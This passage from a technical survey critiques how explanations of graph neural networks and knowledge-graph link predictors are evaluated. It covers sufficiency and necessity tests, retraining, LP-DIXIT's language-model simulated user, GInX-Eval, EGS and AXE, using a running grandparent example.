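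This pattern can also arise without redundancy. If a model classifies a node mainly from the node's own features, almost any change to the edges will leave its prediction unchanged, so nearly every explanation will be sufficient and hardly any necessary. Keeping only a few random edges would help distinguish the two cases. They would usually be sufficient if the model relied on the node's features, but not if it needed one of a few small supports.

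### When the reduced graph looks strange to the model

Faber and colleagues also object to deletion because a reduced graph may be out of distribution, meaning unlike anything in the training data, so a changed prediction doesn't always mean that evidence is missing. This objection applies to both tests.

Kubo, Lamichhane and Difallah (2025), in *RAW-Explainer*, measured how sensitive a model can be to this. They used NBFNet, a graph network that predicts missing triples from the paths between entities, and removed random edges from the graph. They then did the same with a second NBFNet that they had trained on graphs with random edges missing. The scores are mean reciprocal ranks (MRR), the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct entity, so 1 is perfect:

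| Edges removed | NELL-995, original model | NELL-995, second model | WN18RR, original model | WN18RR, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.462 | 0.472 | 0.551 | 0.553 |
| 10% | 0.130 | 0.455 | 0.437 | 0.496 |
| 50% | 0.057 | 0.364 | 0.196 | 0.289 |

On NELL-995, a graph of general facts, removing a tenth of the edges lowered the original model's score by 72% but the second model's by only 4%. The remaining edges therefore contained enough evidence for most of the predictions, so missing evidence can't explain the original model's large drop. On WN18RR, a graph of relations between word meanings, the gap between the models is much smaller.

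If unusual graphs tend to weaken a prediction, a good explanation can fail the sufficiency test and an irrelevant one can pass the necessity test. Conversely, a model with a default class will predict that class for almost any fragment, so nearly every explanation for that class will look sufficient.

One remedy is to run the tests on the second model, which was trained on incomplete graphs. Kubo and colleagues do this while training their explainer, using a second model trained on graphs in which edges far from the query are more likely to be missing. But the second model may have learned to use evidence that the original doesn't, because the usual evidence was often missing during its training. An explanation that passes the tests on the second model may therefore not be faithful to the original.

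### The result depends on what the test changes

"Keep only the explanation" can mean deleting all other edges, setting the other nodes' features to zero, or deleting a random selection of what lies outside. Azzolin, Longa and colleagues (2025), in *Reconsidering Faithfulness in Regular, Self-Explainable, and Domain Invariant GNNs*, show that the common measures all fit one template:

$$\text{Suf}(S) = E_{G' \sim p_S}\left[d(G, G')\right], \qquad \text{Nec}(S) = E_{G' \sim p_C}\left[d(G, G')\right]$$

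Here *d* measures how much the model's output differs between the original graph *G* and a changed graph *G′*. The test samples changes outside the explanation from the distribution $p_S$ and changes inside it from $p_C$. A sufficient explanation has a low Suf, and a necessary one has a high Nec.

Azzolin and colleagues prove that, for some models and graphs, switching from one distribution of changes to another moves the same explanation's score across the whole range of *d*. A bank that had to certify its explanations could therefore choose a test that made them look faithful, so the researchers want anyone who reports such a score to disclose the settings.

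Their experiment is less conclusive than the proof. They measured the sufficiency of explanations from three networks on a synthetic dataset, rescaled so that higher is better. One test could swap everything outside the explanation for the corresponding part of another graph and remove random edges. The other test only removed a fixed number of random edges outside the explanation. On data like the training data, the network LECI scored 81 and GSAT scored 78 on the first test, while LECI scored 82 and GSAT scored 84 on the second. The scores varied by 1 to 3 points between training runs, so the change in ranking could be noise. GSAT's six-point rise from the first test to the second is clearer evidence that the choice of test matters.

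Azzolin and colleagues also prove that fid<sub>+</sub> and PN ignore irrelevant edges in an explanation. In the grandparent example, {a1, a2} gets the maximum score for necessity with or without all six irrelevant triples added. Another measure, which deletes a random share of the explanation's edges, has the same flaw. They found that such a measure gave GSAT's explanations 18 out of 100 with the top 30% of edges kept and 21 with the top 90%.

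Their solution is to delete a fixed number of edges at random from the explanation, with the number based on the average graph size in the dataset. The more irrelevant edges an explanation contains, the less likely the deletions are to hit one that matters. With this measure, GSAT scored 54 for the small explanations and 34 for the large ones.

The change fixes the size problem but not the redundancy problem. Suppose the test deletes two triples from the explanation and counts how often the rule's prediction changes. If the explanation contains all ten triples, deleting a pair changes the prediction for only 2 of the 45 possible pairs, {a1, a2} and {b1, b2}, so the score falls from 1 to 0.04. The set {a1, a2, b1} scores 1/3. But each support still scores 0, because deleting both of its triples leaves another support in place. If the test deletes only one triple, every explanation scores 0.

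Perfect scores can also be uninformative for another reason. Azzolin and colleagues call an explanation strictly faithful if no change outside it affects the model's output and every change inside it does. They prove that for injective networks, which preserve every difference between their inputs, only one explanation is strictly faithful when the changes add nothing new to the graph. It is the whole neighbourhood within the model's reach for a node prediction, and the entire graph for a graph prediction. This explanation is the same whatever the model has learned, so a useful explanation has to allow small changes in the output.

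### Removing facts from a knowledge graph

Removing a triple after training doesn't change the predictions of some link prediction models. DistMult without a graph network, for example, predicts using only the vectors it learned during training. The triple (Louis, hasParent, Anne) helped shape those vectors, but the model doesn't look it up when it makes a prediction. To measure the triple's effect, one has to retrain the model without it.

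Lonardi and colleagues build their framework for such models around retraining. Let *R* be the rank of the predicted entity before retraining and *R′* its rank afterwards, with 1 the best. They look for sets of triples *X* that are as small as possible and have the largest possible effect Ψ:

$$\Psi_{\text{necessary}}(X) = R' - R, \qquad \Psi_{\text{sufficient}}(X) = R - R'$$

Finding necessary explanations and finding sufficient ones are versions of one problem. For a necessary explanation, the new model trains on everything except *X*, and a large drop in the ranking counts in favour of *X*. For a sufficient one, it trains on *X* alone, as before.

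Retraining for every candidate takes a lot of computation, so explainers use shortcuts. Kelpie tests sufficiency by copying triples to other entities. To test a1 = (A, hasParent, P) as an explanation of (A, hasGrandparent, C), it picks another entity D, adds (D, hasParent, P) to the graph and checks whether (D, hasGrandparent, C) becomes more likely. This makes the search feasible, but it replaces the original test with an easier one. The graph still contains b1 and b2, so under the grandparent rule the copied triple is enough to make D a grandchild of C, and a1 passes even though it is only half of a support.

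Lonardi and colleagues also tested necessary explanations. They took 50 correct predictions that the model ranked first, removed the triples each explainer had picked, and retrained the model. Kelpie picked 3.9 triples per prediction on average, and the right answer still ranked first in 72% of cases after they were removed. With methods that removed a single triple, including a restricted version of Kelpie, it stayed first in 78 to 96% of cases. Either the explainers often missed the evidence that mattered, or the rest of the graph contained enough to replace it.

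Retraining makes the second possibility more likely, because the new model can learn from the remaining triples. It also reduces the problem of strange inputs, since the new model has never seen the missing triples. But the result then shows how well a model can learn without those triples, not necessarily whether the original model relied on them.

A graph network such as the RGCN takes the graph as input for each prediction, so one can remove edges without retraining. In *Path-based Explanation for Knowledge Graph Completion*, Chang, Ye and colleagues (2024) removed the paths that their explainer, Power-Link, had ranked highest and counted how often the predicted triple fell in rank. For an RGCN with DistMult on FB15k-237, a subset of Freebase, the triple fell in 23% of cases after they removed one path, 35% after three and 43% after five. This increase is consistent with a model that can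 use other paths when some are removed. However, removing more edges also makes the graph less like the one the model was trained on, and separating the two effects would require a comparison with random paths of the same length.

Kubo and colleagues measure only sufficiency in their main results. They give each explainer a fixed budget of 25 to 1,000 edges, feed the selected edges back to the original NBFNet, and measure the MRR of the true entity. This protocol handles redundancy well. With the exact grandparent model and a budget of two triples, each of the four supports would get a full score, and {a1, a2} would get zero. With a larger budget, adding a second support would not change an explainer's score.

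The results on WN18RR show how much of the score a simple method can achieve:

| Method | 25 edges | 100 edges | 1,000 edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAW-Explainer | 0.455 | 0.499 | 0.521 |
| Random walk with the same settings | 0.457 | 0.498 | 0.521 |
| PGExplainer | 0.459 | 0.470 | 0.483 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.420 | 0.438 | 0.453 |

RAW-Explainer learns weights for the edges and then uses a random walk to choose a connected region. The random walk in the second row has no learned weights but also starts from the query entity and the model's top two predictions. It does equally well, so on this dataset an explainer scores well mostly by connecting the query entity to the likely answers. That may be a good way to choose edges, but the score is little evidence of which edges the model uses.

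Strange inputs can also distort this protocol's scores, because the final score comes from the original model, not the second one. On NELL-995, GNNExplainer's MRR fell from 0.318 with 50 edges to 0.178 with 1,000. If the 1,000 edges include the 50, they contain at least as much evidence, so the extra edges must have pushed the model toward wrong answers or produced a graph it couldn't handle.

Scoring by the true entity can also reward selections that depart from the model. As RAW-Explainer's selection grew from 50 to 1,000 edges on WN18RR, its MRR rose from 0.489 to 0.521, but its fid<sub>−</sub>, here the average change in reciprocal rank compared with the full graph, worsened from 0.126 to 0.181. A selection that moves the true entity from tenth place to first raises the MRR, although it no longer reproduces what the model did. This makes fid<sub>−</sub> the better measure of how well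 a selection explains the model.

### Input×Gradient and the order of deletion

*Measuring What Matters* (Nerini, Zaffaroni and colleagues, 2026) scores the explainer's whole ranking of edges instead of a fixed set. It removes edges one at a time, starting with the one the explainer ranks highest. Effective Compactness is the number of removals needed to change the prediction, up to a limit of 100, so lower is better.

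Pertinence compares this order with random ones. Let *C(k)* be the model's output for the original prediction after the first *k* removals, $C_j(k)$ the output after *k* removals in the random order *j*, and *K* the Effective Compactness. With *N* random orders,

$$\text{Pertinence} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \mathbb{1}\left[C(k) < C_j(k)\right]$$

This is the share of steps at which removing edges in the explainer's order has weakened the prediction more than removing them in a random order. Ties count as failures. The comparison partly corrects for strange inputs, because both graphs have lost the same number of edges. Nerini and colleagues also have versions for node features, which replace a feature's value with one from a typical example of another class instead of deleting it.

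They tested eight explainers on five datasets, using each dataset for a task about nodes and a task about links. Three datasets involve classification, such as predicting a paper's subject or whether one paper cites another. The other two involve predicting a number, such as a film's average rating. The results for edges on the classification tasks include:

| Explainer | Pertinence, nodes | Compactness, nodes | Pertinence, links | Compactness, links | Seconds per link |
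|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input×Gradient | 0.86 | 38.4 | 0.83 | 50.9 | 0.02 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.87 | 37.0 | 0.84 | 48.7 | 0.73 |
| Saliency | 0.68 | 42.1 | 0.63 | 55.4 | 0.02 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.54 | 42.8 | 0.54 | 63.3 | 1.75 |
| GraphMask | 0.43 | 61.4 | 0.31 | 82.9 | 12.43 |

Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the gradient of the output with respect to that value. It is one of the simplest explainers, but it matches or beats the more complex ones on most measures. Integrated gradients is slightly better on edges but takes far longer, so Nerini and colleagues recommend Input×Gradient as the default. GNNExplainer does much better on node features than on edges, with a node-feature Pertinence of 0.90 for node classification, compared with 0.94 for Input×Gradient.

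Nerini and colleagues compared only open-source explainers that could handle all the tasks and score both edges and features, which excluded PGExplainer and SubgraphX, among others. The link tasks also use graphs without labelled relations, so the ranking may not hold for knowledge graphs. The team's own software is proprietary, which makes the results harder to check.

Both measures reward an explainer for breaking the prediction quickly, which is a form of necessity. Applying them to the exact grandparent model, whose output is 1 if the rule holds and 0 otherwise, shows what happens when the evidence is redundant. The figures are averages over random orders wherever the explainer doesn't rank the triples:

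| Triples at the top of the ranking | Effective Compactness | Pertinence |
|---|---|---|
| a1, a2 | 2 | 0.48 |
| All four relevant triples, in random order | 2.67 | 0.35 |
| a1, b1 | 5 | 0.15 |
| None (all ten in random order) | 5.87 | 0.11 |

An explainer that finds only one complete support does little better than chance, because the other support is still intact after two removals. The set {a1, a2} scores best, even though it is not enough for the prediction.

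Even that ranking has a Pertinence below 0.5, the value Nerini and colleagues treat as random. Until the prediction changes, the explainer's order can at best tie with a random one, and ties count as failures. If the graph contained only one support, an explainer that ranked one of its triples first would score 0.8. Nerini and colleagues acknowledge that ties can push the score below 0.5, but they still recommend in their guidelines that explanations with such scores be rejected. A real network's output usually shifts a little with each removal, so ties should be rarer than in this example. However, the preference for {a1, a2} also appears in Effective Compactness, so it doesn't depend on ties.

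Input×Gradient and GNNExplainer are harder to compare because GNNExplainer looks for a set of edges sufficient for the prediction. When the evidence is redundant, it can find such a set and still score poorly on this benchmark. The benchmark supports using Input×Gradient to find edges whose removal quickly weakens a prediction, but it is weaker evidence that the highest-ranked edges are together sufficient for that prediction.

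One would test that by running the procedure in reverse, starting with no triples, adding them in the explainer's order and counting how many it takes to restore the prediction. In the grandparent example, the ranking that starts with a1 and b1 would need two triples, and the one that starts with a1 and a2 would need five on average, the reverse of their Effective Compactness. Reporting the two counts separately would show whether an explainer finds what is sufficient for a prediction or what is necessary for it.

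## Scoring by how well an explanation lets a user or a second model predict

A benchmark can also score explanations without a list of references by giving credit when an explanation helps a user or a second model recover the answer. A language model can stand in for the user, or the second model can be trained for the purpose. This tests whether a reader can use the explanation, whereas deleting triples and rerunning the model tests whether the explanation matters to the model. In the family example, a reader who knows what "parent" and "child" mean can reach C from any of the four supports, so all four can earn full credit even if nobody listed them in advance.

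### A language model in place of the user

Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi (2025), in *LP-DIXIT*, built a score for link prediction on this idea. It relies on forward simulatability, the theory that people understand a prediction if they can guess it from the input the model had. User studies often measure this by asking people for a guess without the explanation and another with it. Experts in a graph's subject are hard to recruit, so Barile and colleagues have a language model do the guessing:

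1. The link predictor completes a query such as (A, hasGrandparent, ?) with the entity it ranks first.
2. The language model guesses the missing entity from the query alone.
3. It guesses again with the triples of the explanation added to the prompt.
4. The score is the change in correctness, where a correct guess is one that matches the link predictor's answer.

For a query *q* and an explanation *x*, the score is

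$$F(q, x) = \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, x) = LP(q)\right] - \mathbb{1}\left[S(q, \emptyset) = LP(q)\right]$$

where *LP(q)* is the link predictor's answer, *S(q, x)* is the guess with the explanation and *S(q, ∅)* is the guess without it. The score is 1 if a wrong guess became right, −1 if a right guess became wrong, and 0 otherwise. Some invented guesses show each case:

| Query | Link predictor's answer | Explanation | Guess without | Guess with | Score |
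|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's grandparent | C | {a1, b1} | someone else | C | 1 |
| A's grandparent | C | {a2, b2} | someone else | C | 1 |
| A's grandparent | C | {a1} | someone else | someone else | 0 |
| Louis XIV's spouse | Maria Theresa | the same marriage, reversed | Maria Theresa | Maria Theresa | 0 |
| Louis XIV's parent | Anne of Austria | his brother's parent is Louis XIII | Anne of Austria | Louis XIII | −1 |

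The two hasChild triples score the same as the two hasParent triples, so the false zero is gone. In the last row, the second guess is as true as the first, since Louis XIII was Louis XIV's father, but only a match with the link predictor's answer counts. The prompt makes such cases more likely because it asks the language model to complete a true statement rather than predict the link predictor's choice.

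GRainsaCK, a software library by Barile and colleagues, automates the procedure from training the link predictor to scoring the explanations. It picks the predictions to explain from the triples that the link predictor ranks highest. This reduces the conflict between true answers and predicted ones, but leaves out wrong predictions, which users may most need explained.

The library offers four kinds of prompt, with or without solved example queries and with or without a list of entities to choose from. The list keeps the language model's answers within the graph, but it makes lucky guesses more likely. A random guess from a list of ten is right one time in ten.

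The average score over many predictions is the language model's accuracy with explanations minus its accuracy without them. An average of 0 can mean that no explanation made a difference, or that they helped as often as they did harm, so GRainsaCK can also report the share of predictions with each score. The accuracy without explanations doesn't depend on the explainer, so for a fixed set of predictions and a fixed language model, ranking explainers by average score is the same as ranking them by accuracy with explanations.

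The subtraction affects comparisons between datasets and between language models. If a language model already answers 80% of the questions correctly without an explanation, the best possible average score is 0.2. When the model already predicts a fact correctly, a perfect explanation scores 0, the same as an irrelevant one that leaves the answer unchanged. Language models are commonly trained on Wikipedia, the source of DBpedia, so this problem probably affects scores on GRainsaCK's DBpedia graphs. The library's example configurations use Llama 3.1, and a newer model that answers more of the questions correctly without explanations could give the same explanations lower scores. Replacing people's names with arbitrary labels would remove most of this prior knowledge while leaving the predicates readable.

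### Checking the simulated user against ratings

To test whether a language model can stand in for users, Barile and colleagues used the intuitiveness ratings in FrenchRoyalty-200k. They used quantiles to divide the ratings into three classes: very intuitive (1), somewhat intuitive (0) and not intuitive (−1). They scored the same explanations with the language model and compared the two sets of labels. *LP-DIXIT* reports "an overall agreement" with the users. GRainsaCK can break the agreement down by class, and Barile (2025) released the raw results in *Results of LP-DIXIT experiments*.

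The breakdown matters because the classes mean different things for ratings and scores. A rating of −1 means that people found the explanation unintuitive compared with the others, while a score of −1 means that the explanation turned a correct guess into a wrong one. The two hasChild triples may be unintuitive, but they would rarely mislead anyone about who the grandparent is.

The language model can also give −1 only where its first guess was right. If its first guess is right for 10% of the explanations, and the quantiles put a third of all explanations in the lowest class, it can match at most 30% of the −1 ratings, however well it imitates a user.

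Quantiles also make the classes relative. If every explanation had a rating between 0.6 and 0.9, the lowest third would still count as not intuitive. Since the average ratings are imprecise, explanations near a cut-off may fall into one class or another by chance.

GRainsaCK also includes FRUNI and FTREE for this test, and Barile and colleagues label every explanation in them as valuable. A simulated user that gave every explanation a 1 would agree perfectly with these labels, so these datasets can't show whether the language model recognises a bad explanation.

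A direct test would give people and the language model the same guessing tasks with the same explanations. *Link Prediction and Explanations on Knowledge Graphs* (d'Amato, 2025) lists a user study and a score with more than three values as next steps.

### Explanations that help without being faithful

LP-DIXIT does not use the link predictor after the first step. Even if the link predictor relies only on hasChild triples, {a1, b1} scores 1 because it leads the language model to C.

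The explainer in *LPX-AbPoint* (Barile, d'Amato and Fanizzi), for example, may add a hypothetical fact that is missing from the graph but would complete a logical derivation. The paper illustrates this with the prediction that John and Jane are married. The graph records John as a party to a marriage, and its schema implies that two parties to the same marriage are married to each other. The explainer adds the missing fact that Jane is the other party.

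A reader can follow that derivation easily, but the link predictor can't have learned from a triple that the graph doesn't contain. Barile and colleagues also describe the method as generally independent of the link predictor's embeddings. Yet they found the method's explanations more useful, as measured by LP-DIXIT, than those of methods restricted to facts in the graph. They call LP-DIXIT a proxy for an explanation's utility, which is accurate as long as utility isn't confused with faithfulness.

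An explanation can also help a model predict by naming the answer. The triple b1 = (P, hasParent, C) doesn't connect A to anyone, but it contains the name C. A language model that sees it may answer C because the prompt contains few other names. In that case b1 scores 1, although it is only half of a support.

This bears on the main result of the comparison in *LP-DIXIT*, that the most effective explanations consist of a single fact. CRIAGE, one of the explainers in the GRainsaCK library that return a single fact, considers only facts that share their object with the prediction. Its explanations therefore always contain the answer, unless someone hides the name when turning the triples into text. The library also has a baseline that returns random triples involving the object of the prediction. CRIAGE's lead over that baseline would show how much it contributes beyond the name.

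### Retraining after removing the important edges

The second guesser can also be a graph network. *GInX-Eval* starts from a trained model and an explainer's ranking of the edges in every graph. It removes the top-ranked share *t* of edges from all the training and test graphs, fine-tunes the model on the reduced training graphs, and measures its accuracy on the reduced test graphs. The score is

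$$\text{GInX}(t) = 1 - \text{accuracy}(t)$$

A high score means that the model can't recover the labels from what is left, so the removed edges carried information. Fine-tuning lets the model get used to incomplete graphs, which a plain deletion test does not. A second score, EdgeRank, rewards explainers whose highest-ranked edges do the most damage:

$$\text{EdgeRank} = \sum_{t = 0, 0.1, \ldots, 0.8} (1 - t)\left[\text{GInX}(t + 0.1) - \text{GInX}(t)\right]$$

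The same procedure can check a benchmark's reference explanations. *GInX-Eval* compares three artificial explainers: Truth ranks the reference edges first, Inverse ranks them last, and Random ranks all edges at random. On a synthetic dataset where the model must distinguish houses from grids, accuracy fell sharply once 10% of the edges were removed under Truth and 20% under Random, but it didn't fall under Inverse. Without fine-tuning, accuracy fell under all three, even when the removed edges were irrelevant.

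The result for Inverse is more informative. The references cover about 4% of the edges in MUTAG, so Inverse can remove 90% of the edges without removing any reference edges. Accuracy stayed constant, which means the reference edges and a few others are enough for a fine-tuned model.

The results for Truth are weaker evidence. On every dataset with references except benzene, removing edges at random did about as much damage as removing the references. *GInX-Eval* suggests that random removal soon hits a few reference edges, which may be enough to spoil the whole pattern. A high score therefore doesn't show that an explainer found the reference. A score below Random is a clearer sign of a poor explainer, and GradCAM, integrated gradients, occlusion, RCExplainer and PGExplainer all scored below it. GNNExplainer did about as well as Random and Truth. Nerini and colleagues, who didn't retrain,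 ranked integrated gradients far above GNNExplainer on edges.

Redundant evidence may account for some of that difference. *GInX-Eval* acknowledges that when edges are correlated, accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone. Suppose a model relies only on the two hasParent triples, and each prediction is a separate graph with the four family triples and six irrelevant ones. Half the graphs have a negative label. Removing a1 and b1 breaks the original model, but fine-tuning can teach it to use a2 and b2 instead. If the fine-tuned model fails only when all the evidence for one family tie is gone, the scores are:

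| Order of removal | Removals before the fine-tuned model fails | EdgeRank |
|---|---|---|
| a1, b1, six irrelevant triples, a2, b2 | 9 | 0.10 |
| All ten triples in random order | 5.87 on average | 0.26 |
| a1, a2, then the rest | 2 | 0.45 |

The first row is a faithful ranking for the original model, but it scores lower than a random one. Plain deletion would give a1 and b1 credit, because the original model can't replace them. As with retrained link predictors, the score after retraining reflects what a model could learn without those edges, so it is better suited to inspecting a dataset's references than to ranking explainers. *GInX-Eval* also proposes its procedure as a validation tool rather than for routine use, but for a different reason, which is that retraining takes a lot of computation.

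### Training on the explanation and testing under a shift

Zhang and colleagues use retraining in the opposite way. Their Explanation-Generalization Score (EGS) trains a new model to rely on the explanation, then tests it on graphs unlike the training data. The reasoning is that a true cause predicts the label everywhere, while a coincidence may stop working when the data change. The score is the relative gain over a model trained without explanations:

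$$\text{EGS} = \frac{\text{Perf}_{\text{guided}} - \text{Perf}_{\text{base}}}{\text{Perf}_{\text{base}}} \times 100\%$$

Perf is the balanced accuracy on the shifted data. To create the shifts, Zhang and colleagues divide each dataset into four parts by a property such as molecular weight, then train on one part and test on the other three.

The guided model still receives the whole graph, with nothing deleted. During training, a penalty grows with the gradient of the output at every node outside the explanation, which discourages the model from using those nodes.

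Before that, Zhang and colleagues keep the top 30% of nodes in each graph and find the connected pattern that occurs most often among them. They then mark every occurrence of that pattern in the positive graphs. They therefore judge an explainer by one pattern for each training set rather than by its explanations for individual graphs.

The experiment involved training 11,200 models on two synthetic and two molecular datasets. It used four types of graph network, five training runs per split, and ten kinds of training (with no explanation, with the reference explanation, or with explanations from one of eight explainers). For graph attention networks trained with the reference explanation, the main results cover 32 combinations of dataset, property and split. The score was positive in all of them, ranging from 0.01% to 10.58%.

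Those gains are probably too high, because Zhang and colleagues report the largest of the three test results for each training part. If the references had no effect and the three differences were independent noise, the largest would still be positive seven times out of eight. The probability that all 32 results would be positive would then be about 1.4%, so the references probably do help, but the average over the three tests would better estimate how much. With another type of network, GIN, the reference led to negative scores in two of the four splits of the fluoride-carbonyl data.

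The comparison of explainers is less informative. On the dataset where the motif is a triangle, many explainers scored exactly 0. Their most common pattern was a path of three nodes, which occurs almost everywhere in these graphs, so all nodes were marked. The penalty therefore had no effect, and the guided model was the same as the ordinary one. Zhang and colleagues attribute these zeros mainly to their own matching procedure. On MUTAG, most explainers scored above 0 but well below the reference, and Input×Gradient scored below 0 in two splits.

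EGS would not distinguish between the four family supports, since all of them involve the same three nodes, A, P and C. If the penalty applied to triples instead, the result would depend on the shift. A model trained to use only hasParent triples would do well on graphs that contain them but badly on graphs that record the same ties only as hasChild, where an ordinary model might have learned both. If the redundant supports are different motifs and only the most common pattern is kept, an explainer that correctly returns motif A in 60% of the graphs and motif B in the rest gets no credit for motif B, and training may even steer the new model away from it.

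EGS also intentionally measures something other than faithfulness. Suppose the original model relies on the godparent triple. A faithful explainer returns that triple, and a new model trained on it fails where godparents and grandparents are different people. The explainer then gets a low score for correctly describing a bad model. Someone looking for the chemical cause of toxicity may want this low score, but someone auditing the model would not.

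### Recovering the model's own output

AXE ("ground-truth Agnostic eXplanation Evaluation") measures how well the chosen features predict the model's output rather than the true label. In *Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set*, Rawal, Delaney and colleagues (2026) apply it to tables of data, where every case has the same columns. A Rashomon set is a group of models that make similar predictions but may reach them in different ways, like the family model and the godparent model.

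To test the explanation of a case, AXE uses only the *n* features that the explanation ranks highest. It finds the *k* cases in the dataset that are most similar to this one on those features, then predicts the model's output for this case from the model's outputs for those neighbours. An explainer's score is the share of cases in which this prediction is right.

Rawal and colleagues designed AXE around three principles:

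- Local contextualization: the best explanation may differ from case to case.
- Model relativism: it may differ between models, even if their predictions are similar.
- On-manifold evaluation: the score should depend only on how the model treats realistic inputs, not on its behaviour for artificial ones.

One test of AXE used models built to fool two popular explainers, LIME and SHAP. These models base their decisions on race or sex for real data but behave differently on the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP generate, so the explainers identify a harmless feature instead. AXE scored the correct explanation higher than the misleading one in all ten comparisons (0.955 to 1 versus 0.68 to 0.765). A score based on altering the important feature failed in three of the ten, and one based on altering the unimportant features failed in seven. The test was easy for AXE in one respect, because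 a single feature determined the output. Scores around 0.7 for irrelevant features also suggest a high chance level, probably because one output is more common than the other.

The first two principles apply to graphs unchanged. Using the same reference set for every model violates model relativism, which is why the godparent model's faithful explanation scores zero. The third principle would also be useful because some graph models react strongly to missing edges, but AXE's method needs fixed columns, which graphs lack.

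One could instead compare patterns, such as "X has a parent who has a parent Y" for {a1, b1}. A pattern's score would be the share of matching pairs (X, Y) for which the model predicts hasGrandparent. If the model applies the family rule exactly, each of the four supports would score 1. The triple a1 alone would score close to 0, because "X has a parent" does not restrict Y. This method would not require altering a graph or listing the references.

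Some explainers for knowledge graphs already look for such parallels. In an example from d'Amato, the prediction is that Nick Mason's record label is Capitol Records, and the explanation is that he belongs to Pink Floyd, whose label is Capitol. Ringo Starr, the Beatles and Parlophone form the same pattern. CrossE, a link predictor that also searches for explanatory paths, treats an explanation as more reliable when it finds more such cases. But it counts facts in the graph, whereas a faithfulness score would have to count the model's predictions.

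Even then, redundant evidence would limit what the score can detect. AXE takes nothing from the model except its outputs on the dataset, so two models with identical outputs get identical scores for every explanation. In the godparent example, the triple (A, hasGodparent, C) would score 1 for both the family model and the godparent model. The data has no case in which a grandparent is not a godparent, so someone would have to create one by altering the graph to tell the two models apart by their predictions.
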